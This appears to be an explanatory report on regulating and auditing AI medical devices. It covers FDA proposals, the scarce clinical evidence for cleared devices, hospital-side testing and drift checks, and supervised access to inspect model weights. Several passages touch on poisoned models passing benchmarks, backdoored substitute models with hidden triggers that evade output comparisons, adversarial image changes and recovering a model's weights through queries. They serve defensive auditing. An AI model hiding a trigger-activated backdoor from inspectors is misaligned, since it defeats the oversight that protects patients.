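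WSGR's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-part evaluation that borrows from the training of doctors. Companies would first test a device against benchmarks in a set of basic competencies, then confirm its clinical performance in a way that suits the technology. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

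Both parts judge a device mainly by what it does. But a good exam result is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor, because poisoned models have passed standard benchmarks and small changes to exam questions have sharply lowered models' scores. The reliability of these judgments would therefore depend heavily on how demanding the clinical confirmation is.

Monitoring could catch some faults that testing misses. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 cases would appear about ten times a year in a product that handles 100,000 cases a year, but someone would still have to recognise and report those errors.

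The paper's most relevant point about inside access is that developers of foundation models, the large general models on which many medical products depend, could voluntarily give the FDA information in a "master file", which the agency would keep confidential. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares such a developer to a gel capsule maker that may not want to share its recipe with drug companies but can give it to the FDA. A master file would help most when a device maker knows little about the model its product uses. However, a developer could decline to take part, and the file would not necessarily let anyone run tests on the model's weights.

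The comment period for the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices ended on 19 October (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*). The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that is not legally a medical device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Innolitics, a consultancy, raises the more basic problem that the FDA's paper does not address whether the agency's existing legal powers allow its proposals.

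### Evidence behind 1,357 cleared devices

The FDA's recommendations concern what companies should submit. To see how much clinical evidence exists for the products on sale, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
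| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes for patients, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

The search could have missed trials in other registries, or papers that don't name the product. But even ten times as many devices evaluated on patient outcomes would be only about 2% of the total. Most of the studies were observational, and their patient groups were small and similar to one another.

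The other devices may still have been tested, because a company can measure a detector's accuracy on stored X-rays and submit the results without registering a trial. But accuracy alone does not show whether a device helps the people who use it. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest model was accurate but did not clearly help dispatchers, and nobody could have predicted that from its weights.

Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the practice of clearing devices by comparison with older ones, and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. He also warns that other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so a device may reach poorer countries without being tested on local patients.

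### What a hospital can test

A hospital that buys a closed product can normally test it only from outside. It can run the product on its own past X-rays and compare the answers with CT scans or radiologists' diagnoses. It can also run the product for a few months with the results hidden from doctors, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model.

Finding enough of the right patients is often the hard part. Suppose a hospital expects a pneumothorax detector to have a sensitivity of about 90% in patients without a drain and wants to measure this to within 10 percentage points. The usual formula gives the number of such patients it needs:

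n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1² ≈ 35

If 2% of the hospital's chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, and a fifth of those patients have no drain yet, only 1 X-ray in 250 is useful. The hospital would have to review about 8,750 random X-rays to find 35 useful ones. Searching radiology reports for the word "pneumothorax" would be much faster, but it would miss cases the radiologists missed.

A hospital can measure less when a product displays only yes-or-no answers. Before signing a contract, the hospital can ask for numerical scores, the model's version number, advance notice of updates and permission to publish its test results.

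A hospital may also want to know whether a product works equally well for patients of different ethnic origins. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The 2026 Regulation lets hospitals and other users of high-risk AI systems process this data only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. Other parties must not receive or access the data, so a hospital relying on this permission would have to run the test itself and could not send the records to an outside auditor.

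When a product calls a language model over the internet, the supplier can change the model without touching the software in the hospital. The hospital can check for this by sending the same 200 invented cases every week and counting how many answers change. For the steadiest model in the emergency triage study, answers to unchanged cases differed about 0.4% of the time, so the hospital would expect roughly one difference in 200. If it treats five or more as a warning, chance alone would trigger a warning in about 1 week in 700. An update that changed 5% of the answers would trigger one about 97% of the time.

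This check works only for a stable model, because one as erratic as Nemotron would set off the alarm every week. The check also doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse, so the hospital has to repeat its accuracy tests to find out.

The device maker may not have the weights either, if it rents the language model from another company. A notified body could then ask for parameters that the device maker cannot supply. The 2026 Regulation partly addresses this by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the device maker needs to comply with the Act. The extent of that access will depend on the contract and accepted practice.

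Hospitals can get around these limits by choosing a model with published weights. Researchers were able to trace some of MedGemma's changing answers to an internal feature because they could run the model on their own machines. A hospital with the right staff could do the same without patient records leaving the building. It would also decide when to update the model.

### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

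Annex VII gives access rights to notified bodies, but independent researchers have to negotiate for access, and developers can refuse, as some did in the audit of skin-cancer classifiers. The 2026 Regulation lets national bodies that enforce equality law request documents about an AI system from the authority that supervises products on the market. They could use this power to investigate suspected racial bias, but it doesn't let them run the model.

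Companies can instead offer what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The auditor could send instructions to a program on the company's computers that controls what goes in and out. The auditor might submit 500 X-rays and ask for the gradients, the activations in the last layer, or the scores after switching off a feature suspected of detecting chest drains. The program runs the analysis and returns only the results.

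Limiting how much data an auditor can export each day can make copying a model impractical. A model with four billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 8 gigabytes, so exporting it at 10 megabytes a day would take 800 days. But 10 megabytes is enough for the last-layer activations of 2,500 X-rays, assuming 1,000 activations per image at four bytes each. The auditor could also train a probe on the company's machines and export only its AUC.

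Small models are harder to protect in this way. For a score z = w·x + b, the gradient with respect to the inputs is w, so anyone who sees one gradient has every multiplier. Keeping the multipliers secret gives such a model little protection anyway, because a customer who sees precise scores can work them out by changing one input at a time.

The auditor also has to know that the inspected model is the one on sale. Comparing outputs on a few hundred X-rays would expose a careless substitution, but not a second model that differs only when a hidden trigger appears. A better check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file. If anyone alters even one weight, the code changes. The auditor calculates the hash during the inspection, and someone independent of the supplier calculates it again from the software installed in a hospital. If the model runs on the supplier's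 servers, nobody outside can calculate the second hash without the supplier's help.

### Weighing secrecy, security and privacy

Companies have good reasons to protect their weights. A competitor with a copy could sell the same detector without paying for the research, and a notified body that stored copies from dozens of companies would attract thieves. Stolen weights would also help attackers find tiny changes to an image that reverse a diagnosis. To limit these risks, EU law makes access to weights a last resort, subjects it to trade-secret law, and requires notified bodies to keep what they learn confidential. Annex VII does not require the body to receive its own copy, so inspecting the weights on the company's machines would probably be enough.

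Patient privacy is a stronger objection to sharing training data than to sharing weights, although large models can also memorise parts of the records they were trained on. The same controlled access can help protect patients' privacy. To count the training X-rays that show a chest drain, an auditor could run a drain detector on the company's machines and receive two counts, one for patients with pneumothorax and one for those without. The counts would be less informative than the images because the detector will make mistakes, but a radiologist could check a small sample on site.

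Whether white-box access is worth its drawbacks depends on the product. A regulator would gain little from a long dispute over trade secrets if the product is a risk score with a dozen named inputs, because queries work about as well. The case for access is stronger for a model that reads X-rays, or when someone suspects that a third party has altered the weights.

When a company refuses even a supervised inspection on its own machines, cost is a more plausible main reason than the danger of copying. The company has to build the control program, supply the computing power and repeat the inspection after every significant update. A large manufacturer can afford this more easily than a hospital spin-off with one product.
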